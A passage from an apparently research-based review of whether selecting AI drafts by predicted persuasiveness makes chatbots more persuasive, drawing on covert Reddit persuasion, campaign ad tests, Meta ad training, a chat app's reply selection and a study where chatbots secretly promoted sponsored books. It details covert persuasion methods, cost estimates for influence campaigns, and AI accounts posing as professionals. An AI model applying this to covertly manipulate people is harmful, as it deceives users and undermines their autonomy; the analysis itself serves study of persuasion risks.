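No one appears to have repeated the experiment with participants' consent by early December 2026. The moderators cited OpenAI's approach as more ethical because it had tested its models' persuasiveness on downloaded ChangeMyView posts without experimenting on the forum's users. Such a test deceives nobody, but it can't show whether a reply would have changed the original poster's mind.

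*Reddit Conversation Laboratory* describes software that could bring researchers closer to that. The software finds potential participants on Reddit, messages them to ask for consent, and has them talk with a chatbot the researchers designed. It can also record how participants behaved on Reddit before the experiment.

The researchers' argument for secrecy is weaker for a study of selection than for a study of persuasion in general. People who know they may be talking with an AI might resist it more, which would lower its measured effect. But a study of selection would compare people who receive selected replies with people who receive ordinary drafts, and both groups would be told the same thing. Telling them would bias the comparison only if it changed how much better selected replies are than ordinary ones, which is possible but a much smaller concern.

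Later field research has not compared selected with unselected replies either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. This design can measure how persuasion works in everyday use, but not the effect of selecting replies.

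## Whether persuasiveness can be predicted well enough to select on

The estimates for the Reddit tournament assumed a judge that picks the better of two drafts 70% of the time. When researchers have checked predictions of persuasiveness against what changed people's minds, accuracy has usually been lower, from barely above chance to about 65%. Even 60% accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 with the true effects, is useful if the drafts differ in persuasiveness. But selection requires ranking drafts that one model wrote for one occasion, and most of these checks tested something else.

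### Human judgement

Campaigns have long paid experienced people to choose their messages. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople with the measured effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. Both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners, who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations, did no better than the public (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

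Sampling error in the measured effects makes forecasters look somewhat worse in such a test than they are. If measured effects correlate with true ones at 0.5, predictions that correlate with the true effects at 0.4 will correlate with the measured ones at only 0.2. Sampling error also shrinks any measured gap between professionals and laypeople, but it would not hide a large one.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* reports a better result. In it, 1,034 academics, behavioral science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All groups overestimated the effects, which doesn't matter for selection as long as they ranked the messages correctly. But with seven messages and two parties, there were only 14 effects to predict,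 too few to estimate precisely how well the forecasters ranked them.

### Testing candidates on people

Campaigns can measure an ad's effect instead of predicting it. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company. The experiments tested 617 video ads from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched one ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, including those with disappointing results, so publication bias is not a concern.

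Some ads in any experiment do better than others by luck, so Hewitt and colleagues removed the variation expected from sampling error to estimate how much the ads' true effects differ.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects within an experiment | Respondents per ad | Estimated r of the test | Estimated gain from running the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
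| 2018 | 2.27 pp | 1.26 pp | 479 | 0.57 | 0.74 pp |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 pp | 0.37 pp | 348 | 0.33 | 0.12 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 pp | 0.33 pp | 717 | 0.40 | 0.14 pp |

The last two columns apply the formula for the gain to the archive's figures, assuming four ads per test (about the archive's average) and answers that scatter by 20 points in 2020 and 40 points in 2018. The 2018 figure is higher because that year's surveys asked about party and background only after the ad, so the researchers could not use those responses to reduce the noise. The spread for the 2020 races below the presidency is uncertain and could be zero.

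Averaged over all the elections and outcomes, the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half their average effect, so ads that are 50% better or worse than average are common. But an ordinary test often fails to identify them. In 2020, the estimated correlations between test results and true effects were only 0.3 to 0.4, so the tests would have ranked just over 60% of pairs of ads correctly. Measuring effects on people avoids a judge's biases, but with a few hundred respondents per ad and small true differences, it is not much more accurate than a mediocre judge.

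Selection works better with larger tests. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a US Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to produce each ad, $2.50 per test respondent and $200 in advertising per vote gained. The best plan was to spend 10 to 13% of the media budget on making and testing alternative ads. With a budget of $1 million, this would add 1,581 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would gain without testing. With $5 million, it would add 15,197 votes to 25,000. The richer campaign gains proportionally more because it can afford more ads and larger tests, and then shows the winning ad to more people. These figures assume that an ad's advantage over the alternatives shrinks between the survey and the field by the same proportion as its total effect.

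A language model can write another candidate text for almost nothing, so respondents become the main expense. But the spread among the archive's ads may not hold for AI drafts, because campaigns' ads have different scripts, speakers and footage, while drafts from one prompt share a writer and usually an approach.

Hewitt and colleagues also used the archive to test whether general rules could replace experiments. Research assistants coded each ad for features such as tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts and explicit calls to vote. The researchers then checked 39 pairs of features and outcomes across the elections. The only consistent result was that "pushier" ads improved respondents' views of the candidate more than other ads did in both sets of 2020 races, though this did not hold for vote choice. Together, the main features explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects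 on vote choice, depending on the election.

That is a problem for LLM judges that follow a fixed list of criteria, such as the one described earlier that rewards emotional impact and a call to action. It may also be a problem for reward models, because a model trained on one campaign may learn patterns that no longer hold in the next.

### Why the winner of a test looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of several noisy results also means choosing favorable errors, a problem known as selection on error. Suppose a campaign tests ten ads that all have a true effect of 1 pp, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.75 pp. The best result will average about 2.2 pp (1 + 1.54 × 0.75), where 1.54 is the value of m for ten candidates. The campaign would believe it had found an ad twice as good as the others, when all ten are equally effective.

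The problem remains when the ads really differ. If ten ads varied as much as those in the 2020 presidential tests and were tested on samples of the same size, the winner would have a measured lead of about 1.26 percentage points over the average ad but a true lead of about 0.2 points, because chance error in tests of this size varies more than true persuasiveness does.

Running the winner is still the right decision, because on average it is slightly better than the rest, but its measured effect tends to be too high. A sender can correct for this by testing the winner again on new people or by shrinking its measured lead. Under the formula's assumptions, the true lead is on average r² (0.16 here) times the measured lead. Calculating r² requires knowing how much true effects usually differ, which is hard to estimate from a single experiment with four ads. Providing that estimate is one of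 the archive's main uses.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a message that appealed to reciprocity seemed to strengthen people's intentions to follow public health guidelines. About two weeks later, the researchers repeated the test under nearly identical conditions and found no significant effect. They suggest that the earlier result was a false positive, or that opinions about the pandemic had hardened in the meantime.

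The same project casts doubt on the popular shortcut of choosing messages by how persuasive people rate them. In the first two studies, participants rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a standard public health message. When the researchers measured intentions instead, none of the four messages they tested consistently did better than the standard one.

### LLM judges

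Early research on LLM judges mostly didn't measure opinion change. Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, had people and GPT-4 compare the reasons that different models gave for preferring one argument to another. GPT-4's ranking of the models closely matched the human ranking, but people judged only which reasons seemed more persuasive. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected 1.57 million pairs of tweets in which one had received many more likes. The tweets in a pair had similar content and usually came from the same company account within 45 days, so predicting which one got more likes resembles choosing between drafts. But likes measure engagement, and a tweet can be popular among people who already agree with it.

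A judge trained or checked on ratings and likes may choose well-liked messages that are no more persuasive than others. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that making people view a message more positively doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, January 2026) used a more relevant outcome, whether an argument had earned a delta on ChangeMyView. It tested five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o3, on pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair came from the same discussion and used similar vocabulary, but only one had earned a delta. In the simplest version, a model scored each argument from 1 to 10 without seeing the post it answered, and the higher score counted as its choice.

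The researchers then added the original post, and after that a more elaborate method based on six persuasion strategies: attacks on reputation, distraction, manipulative wording, simplification, justification and calls to action. For each strategy, the model first analyzed in writing whether and how the argument used it, then gave a score from 1 to 10. One version averaged the six scores. Another fed them to a small neural network trained on 2,746 other pairs to identify which patterns of scores tend to win.

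| What the choice was based on | Accuracy, lowest to highest of five models | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
| The argument alone | 53.8–56.7% | 0.12–0.21 |
| The argument and the original post | 59.0–62.0% | 0.28–0.37 |
| Average of six strategy scores | 60.6–62.8% | 0.33–0.39 |
| Strategy scores combined by a trained network | 61.3–64.5% | 0.35–0.44 |

With 807 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Including the post clearly improved accuracy. Strategy scoring brought a smaller improvement over a simple score with the post, and the network was significantly better than the plain average only for o3. On economics and politics, the network's accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 65.0%.

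At 60% accuracy, the winner of a 16-draft tournament would be about 0.45 standard deviations better than an average draft, compared with 0.86 at the 70% accuracy assumed for the Reddit experiment. That experiment's judge may have been better or worse than these models, but 0.86 now looks optimistic.

Labruna and colleagues also tried showing the models both arguments at once, as a knockout tournament does, but abandoned the format as unreliable because the models strongly favored whichever argument came second, regardless of content. A sender running a tournament can reduce this bias by making each comparison in both orders and discarding choices that change with the order.

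These accuracies could understate how well a judge can predict average persuasiveness. A delta records one person's reaction, and that person may have rejected the better argument because of mood or personal experience. Even a judge that estimated every argument's average effect correctly would get many pairs wrong.

For selection among AI drafts, however, these figures are more likely to be too high. The arguments on ChangeMyView came from different people, whose skill and effort vary widely, and a careless comment is easy to tell from a good one. Drafts from one model are more alike. Suppose a judge picks the more persuasive argument in 60% of human-written pairs, and its errors are the same size on AI drafts whose true effects vary half as much. The correlation between its scores and the true effects would fall from 0.31 to 0.16, and its accuracy would fall to about 55%. The gain from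 selection would fall to about a quarter of its previous size, because both r and s would have halved.

Capability made little difference among these five models. When they saw only the argument, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was right 56.7% of the time and o3 55.5%. All five were out of date by late 2026, though, and stronger models might do better. Elaraby and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 detected persuasive debate arguments as well as crowd workers did, but matching human judges wouldn't prove much, since untrained people were barely better than chance in the practitioner study.

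### Reward models

A reward model learns from outcomes, so it can in principle pick up patterns that experts and LLM judges miss. The UK reward model is the best evidence that this works, because it made the Llama models more persuasive, which scores unrelated to the true effects could not have done. But the gain depends on both r and s, so the reward model's accuracy remains unknown.

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained and tested three predictors on 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to the charity Save the Children. On conversations held out from training, the predictors explained 1.5% of the variation in whether the listener agreed to give, 15.5% in how much they donated, and 6.3% in whether they went back on what they had said. The first figure was not significantly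 above zero.

It is hard to tell from these percentages how well the predictors could select persuasive messages. All the conversations were about one charity, so differences between topics can't have inflated the percentages. But the predictors read whole conversations, including the listener's side, and the outcome is easy to predict when a listener writes that they would love to contribute. A selector has to score a message before the listener has answered it.

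A selector may still be useful even if its scores explain only a small percentage of the variation in individual people's answers. In the UK experiments, the correlation between one person's answer and a message's true effect was probably only about 0.13, so even perfect knowledge of the true effects would have explained less than 2% of the variation in answers. A fair test of a selector therefore compares its scores with each message's average effect on many people.

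Zeng and colleagues trained a dialogue program to earn high scores from the three predictors, then evaluated the finished program with the same predictors and did not test it on people. They acknowledge that errors in the predictors can carry over into what the program learns. A program that had learned to exploit those errors would still score well in this evaluation.

### Simulated listeners

Another way to avoid recruiting people is to have a language model play the person being persuaded. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) achieved a large improvement in persuading such a listener. They wrote 120 test scenarios, from medical decisions to personal relationships, and gave the listener in each a hidden psychological profile, such as holding firm beliefs or resenting pressure. The listener also followed fixed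 rules, one of which made it permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader had used more than twice without progress.

The persuader was a small model, Qwen3-4B. After each exchange, the researchers asked the listener model three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. They rewarded the persuader when the listener's probability of answering "yes" rose, and again at the end based on the listener's decision. After training, the persuader got the listener to fully accept the proposal in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training.

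This is training rather than selection, but a sender could also use the simulated listener to score candidate messages. If the same simulated listener both chooses the message and judges the outcome, the selector's scores are the measured effects, so r equals 1 by construction. The gain in influence on people depends on how well the simulated reactions correlate with human ones. The simulated acceptance rate could double even if that correlation were zero, because training and selection both favor whatever raises it, including features that would not persuade any person.

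Some of the researchers' own results varied with the listener model and the measure of persuasion. The trained persuader's acceptance rate was 52% with the listener model it had trained against, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna as the listener and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers doubled the weight on the three questions, the persuader still moved the listener's answers about as far, but acceptance fell to 30%. It had learned to make the listener more open without getting a decision. Liu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such skills transfer to people.

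*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulated listeners with real people. Participants reported their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief, while the others changed theirs substantially early on and then moved partway back. The first simulated listener was an ordinary LLM told to play the part of a participant. The second was also given a description of how the relevant beliefs fit together. The third kept an explicit record of probabilities for related beliefs and updated them by rule after each message.

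The test for gullibility was a "naive" persuader that only repeated, in every turn, that the proposition was true, or false. Both LLM listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5. In one case, the ordinary LLM began with almost no belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left it there, but repetition alone moved it the wrong way, to 92% agreement.

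The choice of listener also changed which persuader seemed best. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked second with the ordinary LLM listener, first with the LLM given the extra description, and last with the rule-based listener. A sender who used either LLM listener to select messages might therefore choose empty repetition over an argument. Moore and colleagues warn that optimizing against an unrealistic simulator can systematically favor the wrong strategies.

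The rule-based listener seems more realistic, but the evidence is limited. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real participants and about 64 for the LLM listeners, but the rater was an LLM. When Moore and colleagues tried to reproduce the belief changes of particular people, the rule-based listener's average error was 0.143, against 0.145 for both LLM listeners. This comparison used a single proposition, and they call it a pilot. Neither test measured whether the listener would rank several drafts in the same order as people would.

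### Predicting differences between topics

A predictor can look accurate just by distinguishing topics on which people are easy to persuade from those on which they are not. Suppose the average effects of different topics have a standard deviation of 3 pp, and the effects of messages on the same topic have a standard deviation of 1 pp around that topic's average. A predictor that assigned each message its topic's average effect would correlate with the messages' true effects at 0.95. Given two random messages, almost always on different topics, it would pick the more persuasive one about 90% of the time. But it would give every draft on the same topic the same score, so using it to select among them would yield no gain over choosing at random.

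The campaign ads show the problem on a smaller scale. In 2018, the ads' true effects on candidates' favorability had a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points across the whole archive but 1.07 within experiments. About 60% of the variance was therefore between experiments, and a campaign choosing among its own ads could not use that part. In the 2020 presidential tests, almost all of the variance was within experiments.

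The same problem arises when an LLM forecasts the results of survey experiments. Its forecasts could correlate highly with the results across many experiments even if it only predicts which issues, questions or populations produce large effects. Such forecasts would help researchers plan studies. To show that the LLM can select the more persuasive messages, they would also have to rank the messages within each experiment correctly.

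Differences between people can mislead in a similar way. Labruna and colleagues also used their strategy scores to predict how strongly readers would agree with a claim after reading an argument, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their typical error was 0.82 points, compared with at least 1.44 for simple prompts. But people's final ratings depend heavily on their initial ones, and a low error across many readers and claims doesn't show that the method can find the best of several arguments for one claim. Beating the simple prompts is also weak evidence of understanding persuasion, because their predictions for the charity conversations were off by more than $100, although participants had been paid only $2 to donate from.

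The ChangeMyView pairs avoid the topic problem because both arguments answer the same post. Comparisons within one campaign's experiment also avoid it. These results are the most informative for selection, and they suggest that persuasiveness can be predicted with modest accuracy.

### Measuring a selector directly

An experiment could test how well a selector predicts persuasiveness by comparing its scores with the drafts' measured effects on readers. Researchers would have a model write, say, 50 drafts on each of ten issues, using the same prompt. They would randomly assign readers to drafts, measure their opinions, and calculate the correlation between scores and effects separately for each issue, so that issues on which people are easily persuaded could not inflate it.

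With 100 readers for each of 500 drafts, this would take 50,000 people, fewer than the UK experiments' 76,977 participations. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, each draft's estimated effect would have a standard error of 1.5 pp, probably more than the true differences between drafts. But these errors would largely average out over the 500 drafts. If the true effects within an issue have a standard deviation of about 1 pp, the experiment would measure r × s, which determines the gain from selection, to within about 0.16 pp. It would therefore measure the expected gain from choosing among 16 drafts to within about 0.3 pp.

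The results would also show whether developer-trained models gained little from selection because their drafts are about equally persuasive or because the selector ranked them badly. Researchers could reuse the same readers' answers to test other selectors, such as another reward model, an LLM judge, a simulated listener or a panel of campaign professionals, by having each score the 500 drafts.

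## Whether the gain lasts and reaches behaviour outside surveys

The UK experiments measured opinion within minutes of a conversation that researchers had paid people to have. Campaigns and advertisers care about what people think weeks later, and whether they click, sign, buy or vote. None of the experiments on selection and opinion tested whether the gain lasted for weeks or changed behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from follow-ups of conversations whose messages weren't selected, advertising trials that mostly trained the model writing the ads, and one chat app that selected replies for its live users.

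### Opinion after a month

In Study 1, before the reward model existed, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month after they talked with GPT-4o or read a message from it.

| What GPT-4o provided | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.80 pp | 3.17 pp | 36% |
| Second conversation | 8.99 pp | 3.75 pp | 42% |
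| One 200-word message | 6.05 pp | 3.00 pp | 50% |

None of these messages were selected for predicted persuasiveness, and the later studies that tested selection had no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the gain from selection lasts. If it faded at the same rate as the conversations' whole effect, the 2.32 pp gain for the chat-tuned models would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.0 pp in a month, and the pooled 0.63 pp gain for developer-trained models to about 0.25 pp.

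The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that assumption. The conversation was 2.94 pp more persuasive than the single message immediately afterwards, but only about 0.1 pp more persuasive a month later, with a margin of error of nearly 2 pp. This difference faded faster than the effect of either the conversation or the message. The gain from selecting messages is also a difference between two versions, so it could disappear in the same way.

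American data show that how much of the effect remains also depends on what researchers ask. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had some participants discuss college tuition for illegal immigrants with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and showed others a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Five weeks later, 57% of the chatbot's effect on an index of three questions remained, and 56% of the video's. But the increase in the share of people who supported in-state tuition fell from about 13 to about 5 percentage points, less than 40% of the original increase.

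Testing directly whether the gain lasts would be affordable for a chat-tuned model. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they did in the UK, detecting a remaining gain of 0.9 pp takes about 4,400 people per group at follow-up, and detecting 0.25 pp takes about 56,000. Both figures are probably too low, because a person's original opinion predicts their answer less well after a month.

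### Clicks on advertisements and headlines

Advertising platforms can observe what people do and have enough users to detect small differences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Meta of a writing model called AdLlama, run on 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. An advertiser types a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then favors the ones that perform best.

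The researchers collected old ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to identify which of two texts had drawn more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to train the writing model to produce texts that the reward model scored highly. They had also tried a reward model that predicted each ad's click rate separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which a selector has to do.

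Advertisers in the control group used a model that Meta had built on the same Llama 2 base but trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. AdLlama's click-through rate was 6.7% higher, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The 95% interval for this improvement runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be very small.

Meta thus used the reward model to train the model that wrote the ad text, not to choose among finished drafts. The trial is still relevant to selection because it suggests that a reward model built from past reactions can improve how people respond to real ads, but it can't show how much choosing among drafts would add. Advertisers and the delivery system also selected texts in both groups, but advertisers with AdLlama created more variations for about the same number of ads, 19.9 on average against 16.8 in the control group. The delivery system therefore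 had more versions of each ad to choose from, which may explain part of the higher click rate.

Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a reliable signal. If a text draws more clicks, the extra clicks could come from curious people who buy nothing.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses clicks to train the model that writes the ads. It compares the model's text with text that a merchant or the platform had written by hand for the same product, so any improvement would reflect both the model's general writing ability and its training on clicks.

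*LOLA* (2024) studies how to select among headlines written by people, not AI. The data come from 17,618 tests that the publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, with about four headlines per test and 277 million views in all. Prompting an LLM to pick the winner was no substitute for showing the headlines to readers, so the paper proposes using the LLM's predictions as the starting point for a live test. The software keeps an estimated click rate and a margin of uncertainty for each headline. It shows the headline with the highest plausible rate, then updates the estimate as clicks come in. When the predictions are good, fewer views go to weak headlines than in an ordinary test. The LLM is therefore a way to speed up testing on people, and the relevant control is an ordinary headline test.

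### Selected replies in a live chat app

The best field test of best-of-k selection comes from an entertainment app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Chai, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, GPT-J, a small open model, wrote four candidate replies and a reward model chose one. A randomly assigned control group talked with the same chatbot without the reward model. Neither the Reddit experiment nor Meta's trial made this comparison.

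The researchers trained three reward models on different signs of satisfaction and followed new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three selectors changed what people did over a month, so a gain from selection can last outside a survey. But the selector that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users, so a company that chose by conversation length would have picked the worst one for keeping customers. A campaign that measures opinion right after a chat could make the same mistake.

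The gain also grew with the number of candidates, much as the formula for the selection gain predicts. Going from 4 candidates to 8 lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and going from 4 to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. Since m rises by 0.39 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, the smaller step should give about 53% of the larger one's benefit, and it gave 51%. The close match may be partly luck, because the paper has only a placeholder for the margin of error on the 13.6% figure. Irvine and colleagues also found that each second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%, so extra drafts lose some of their benefit if they slow the replies.

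None of this evidence measures changes in opinion. People who enjoy a fictional character's replies may come back without changing their minds about anything. GPT-J's writing was also weak even by 2023 standards, so a selector probably had plenty of bad replies to avoid.

### Petitions, donations and purchases

A selector trained on opinion change will increase signatures or donations only if the messages that change opinions also change behaviour. Two experiments with 14,779 British adults cast doubt on whether they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in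 the second. The researchers varied the models and prompts but do not describe a selector.

Versions that changed opinions more did not reliably gain more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. The prompt to use facts and evidence was among the best at raising support for the petition, but it raised the signing rate least, by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

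One explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. Opinion changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed and needed prompting to act.

These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few conditions. The true value of the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for the second is even wider. Errors in measuring each condition's effects also pull a correlation towards zero, so a moderate link between opinion and action is still possible.

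Even a moderate correlation between messages' effects on opinion and their effects on behaviour would preserve little of the selection gain. Suppose a selector's scores correlate at 0.3 with the drafts' effects on opinion, and those effects correlate at 0.2 with the drafts' effects on signing. If the scores are related to signing only through opinion, they correlate with the effects on signing at 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If the effects on signing have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts gives an expected gain of 0.21 points, compared with 1.06 points if the scores correlated at 0.3 with the effects on signing. This is a reason for a campaign that wants signatures to train its selector on signing data.

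AI's advantage over people seems to extend to behaviour. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity, and the AI was again more persuasive. But they had instructed it to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy meant for fundraising. The result also compares an AI with people, so it doesn't show what selecting messages would have added.

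The largest behavioural effect comes from a study of shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments, run in early 2026, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

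Most of the difference comes from those instructions. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally reached 26.8%, so telling the model to persuade added 34.4 percentage points. The experiment didn't select messages by predicted persuasiveness. The five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote their replies under different prompts, and the results didn't differ significantly between models. So an unselected draft from a current model can have a large effect on a choice when people have no strong preference to begin with.

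Participants were choosing a free book, not buying one, and when offered $1 in exchange, most gave it up. Only 30% to 39% kept their book, with no significant differences between conditions. If 35% of people keep their book whichever one they chose, about 21% of those in the persuasion condition ended up with a sponsored book they valued at more than $1, compared with 8% in the search condition, which is still a large effect. The effect also held up fairly well after participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, as the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 points.

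### Getting people to talk

Shoppers open a chatbot because they want something from it, but few people seek out a long political conversation with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck for their results. Their participants talked for longer than they had to, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people in a real-world setting by buying ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for talking with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw an ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Without the $1 offer, $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations in which people wrote anything.

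Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person lastingly persuaded, compared with $100 for video ads. This comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that 100% of the chatbot's survey effect would survive in real life, but only 1% of the ads' effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 academics and campaign practitioners who were asked how much of an ad's survey effect would survive. Their median answer was 14%. If 14% applied to both, a persuaded person would cost about $7 with ads and $340 to $530 with a chatbot. The experts were judging video ads, so 14% may be wrong for conversations, but 100% is surely too high. Chen and colleagues noticed that the people they recruited through Meta were less engaged than their survey participants.

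Public distaste might be a further limit. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Respondents found contact by an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human campaigner and more threatening to their autonomy, and they trusted the organization behind it less. The researchers infer that automated persuasion may struggle to reach people. However, the only one of the six outcomes that showed no penalty was willingness to take part, which is the closest to measuring whether messages would reach people. Respondents also imagined a contact that was disclosed as AI, whereas a covert campaign would not disclose this.

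A sender can avoid the recruitment problem by using a chatbot that people already talk to. Kalla's eight-week trial of covert persuasion did this and found little effect. Posts, ads and emails also reach people who never asked for them. But the gain from selection was measured in whole conversations and could be much smaller for one post or email.

### What a small gain amounts to at scale

The usual reply is that small effects add up across a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about the small effect of personalization. If one million people each had a conversation with a developer-trained model, and a selector added the pooled 0.63 pp, their opinions would move by a total of 630,000 extra points, measured on each person's 0 to 100 scale.

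This average shift doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone could move by 0.63 points, or 6,300 people could go from complete opposition to complete support while the rest kept the same views.

A gain of 0.63 pp therefore does not mean that 0.63% of people, or 6,300 in a million, were converted. That many would cross the midpoint of the scale if opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved by the same amount. Fewer would cross if most people were near the two ends.

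Even those who crossed would have changed their answer on only one policy, which is much less than changing their vote. Some would already have favored the party the sender supports, some would care more about other issues, and some would not vote. The UK experiments had no questions about voting. An opposing campaign could also use a selector, and the two gains might then largely cancel out.

The gain would probably also be smaller by election day. If about 39% of it remained after a month, the average shift would be 0.25 points. If conversations outside surveys were also only 14% as effective as those in them, the shift would be about 0.03 points.

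The hard part is reaching a million people. At the response rate of Chen and colleagues' paid ads, a sender would have to show the ad to about 113 million people, more than the population of the UK, and pay about $3.7 million for the conversations. Selection increases the effect of each conversation by about 6%, so a sender could get the same total shift by holding 64,000 more conversations without it, for about $240,000. That makes selection worth roughly 24 cents per conversation. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run their model, so writing 20 drafts of every reply could cost up to a dollar, plus the cost of scoring them. At a tenth of that price, the drafts would cost 10 cents and selection could pay for itself, especially for a sender who had already reached everyone willing to talk.

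## What selection changes in the messages, and the cost in accuracy

Selecting drafts only for predicted persuasiveness makes false claims more common if the highest-scoring drafts tend to contain more of them. In the UK experiments, selection made chat-tuned models slightly less accurate and had no detectable effect on the accuracy of developer-trained ones. Prompts and newer models reduced accuracy far more than selection did. Other researchers have trained models on what persuades a simulated audience, and some of these models then fabricated information several times as often as before.

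### What a selector favors

The formula for the selection gain also applies to side effects. If a feature of the drafts has a standard deviation of d and a correlation of c with the selector's scores, selection changes the feature's average by m × c × d. Suppose the number of claims in a draft has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.15 with the scores. Choosing from 12 drafts then adds about 0.24 claims to each reply, or 1.2 over five replies, although nobody designed the selector to count claims. The same calculation applies to length, flattery or invented statistics.

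A selector can only choose from what the writing model already drafts. If 1% of drafts contain an invented statistic, a selector with 12 candidates can send an invented statistic at most about 11% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²), and only if it always ranks such drafts first. Training has no such limit, because it changes the model that writes the drafts, and the change can build up over many rounds.

LLM judges probably favor different features than a reward model trained on outcomes does. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared LLMs' judgements of arguments with records of whether the arguments had persuaded people, and found only slight agreement. The LLMs gave too much weight to topical overlap and signs of credibility, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. A tournament judged by an LLM might therefore favor replies that stay close to the original post and mention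 credentials. The judge can't verify those credentials, and in the Reddit experiment, accounts posed as people with relevant professions.

### Counting and checking the claims

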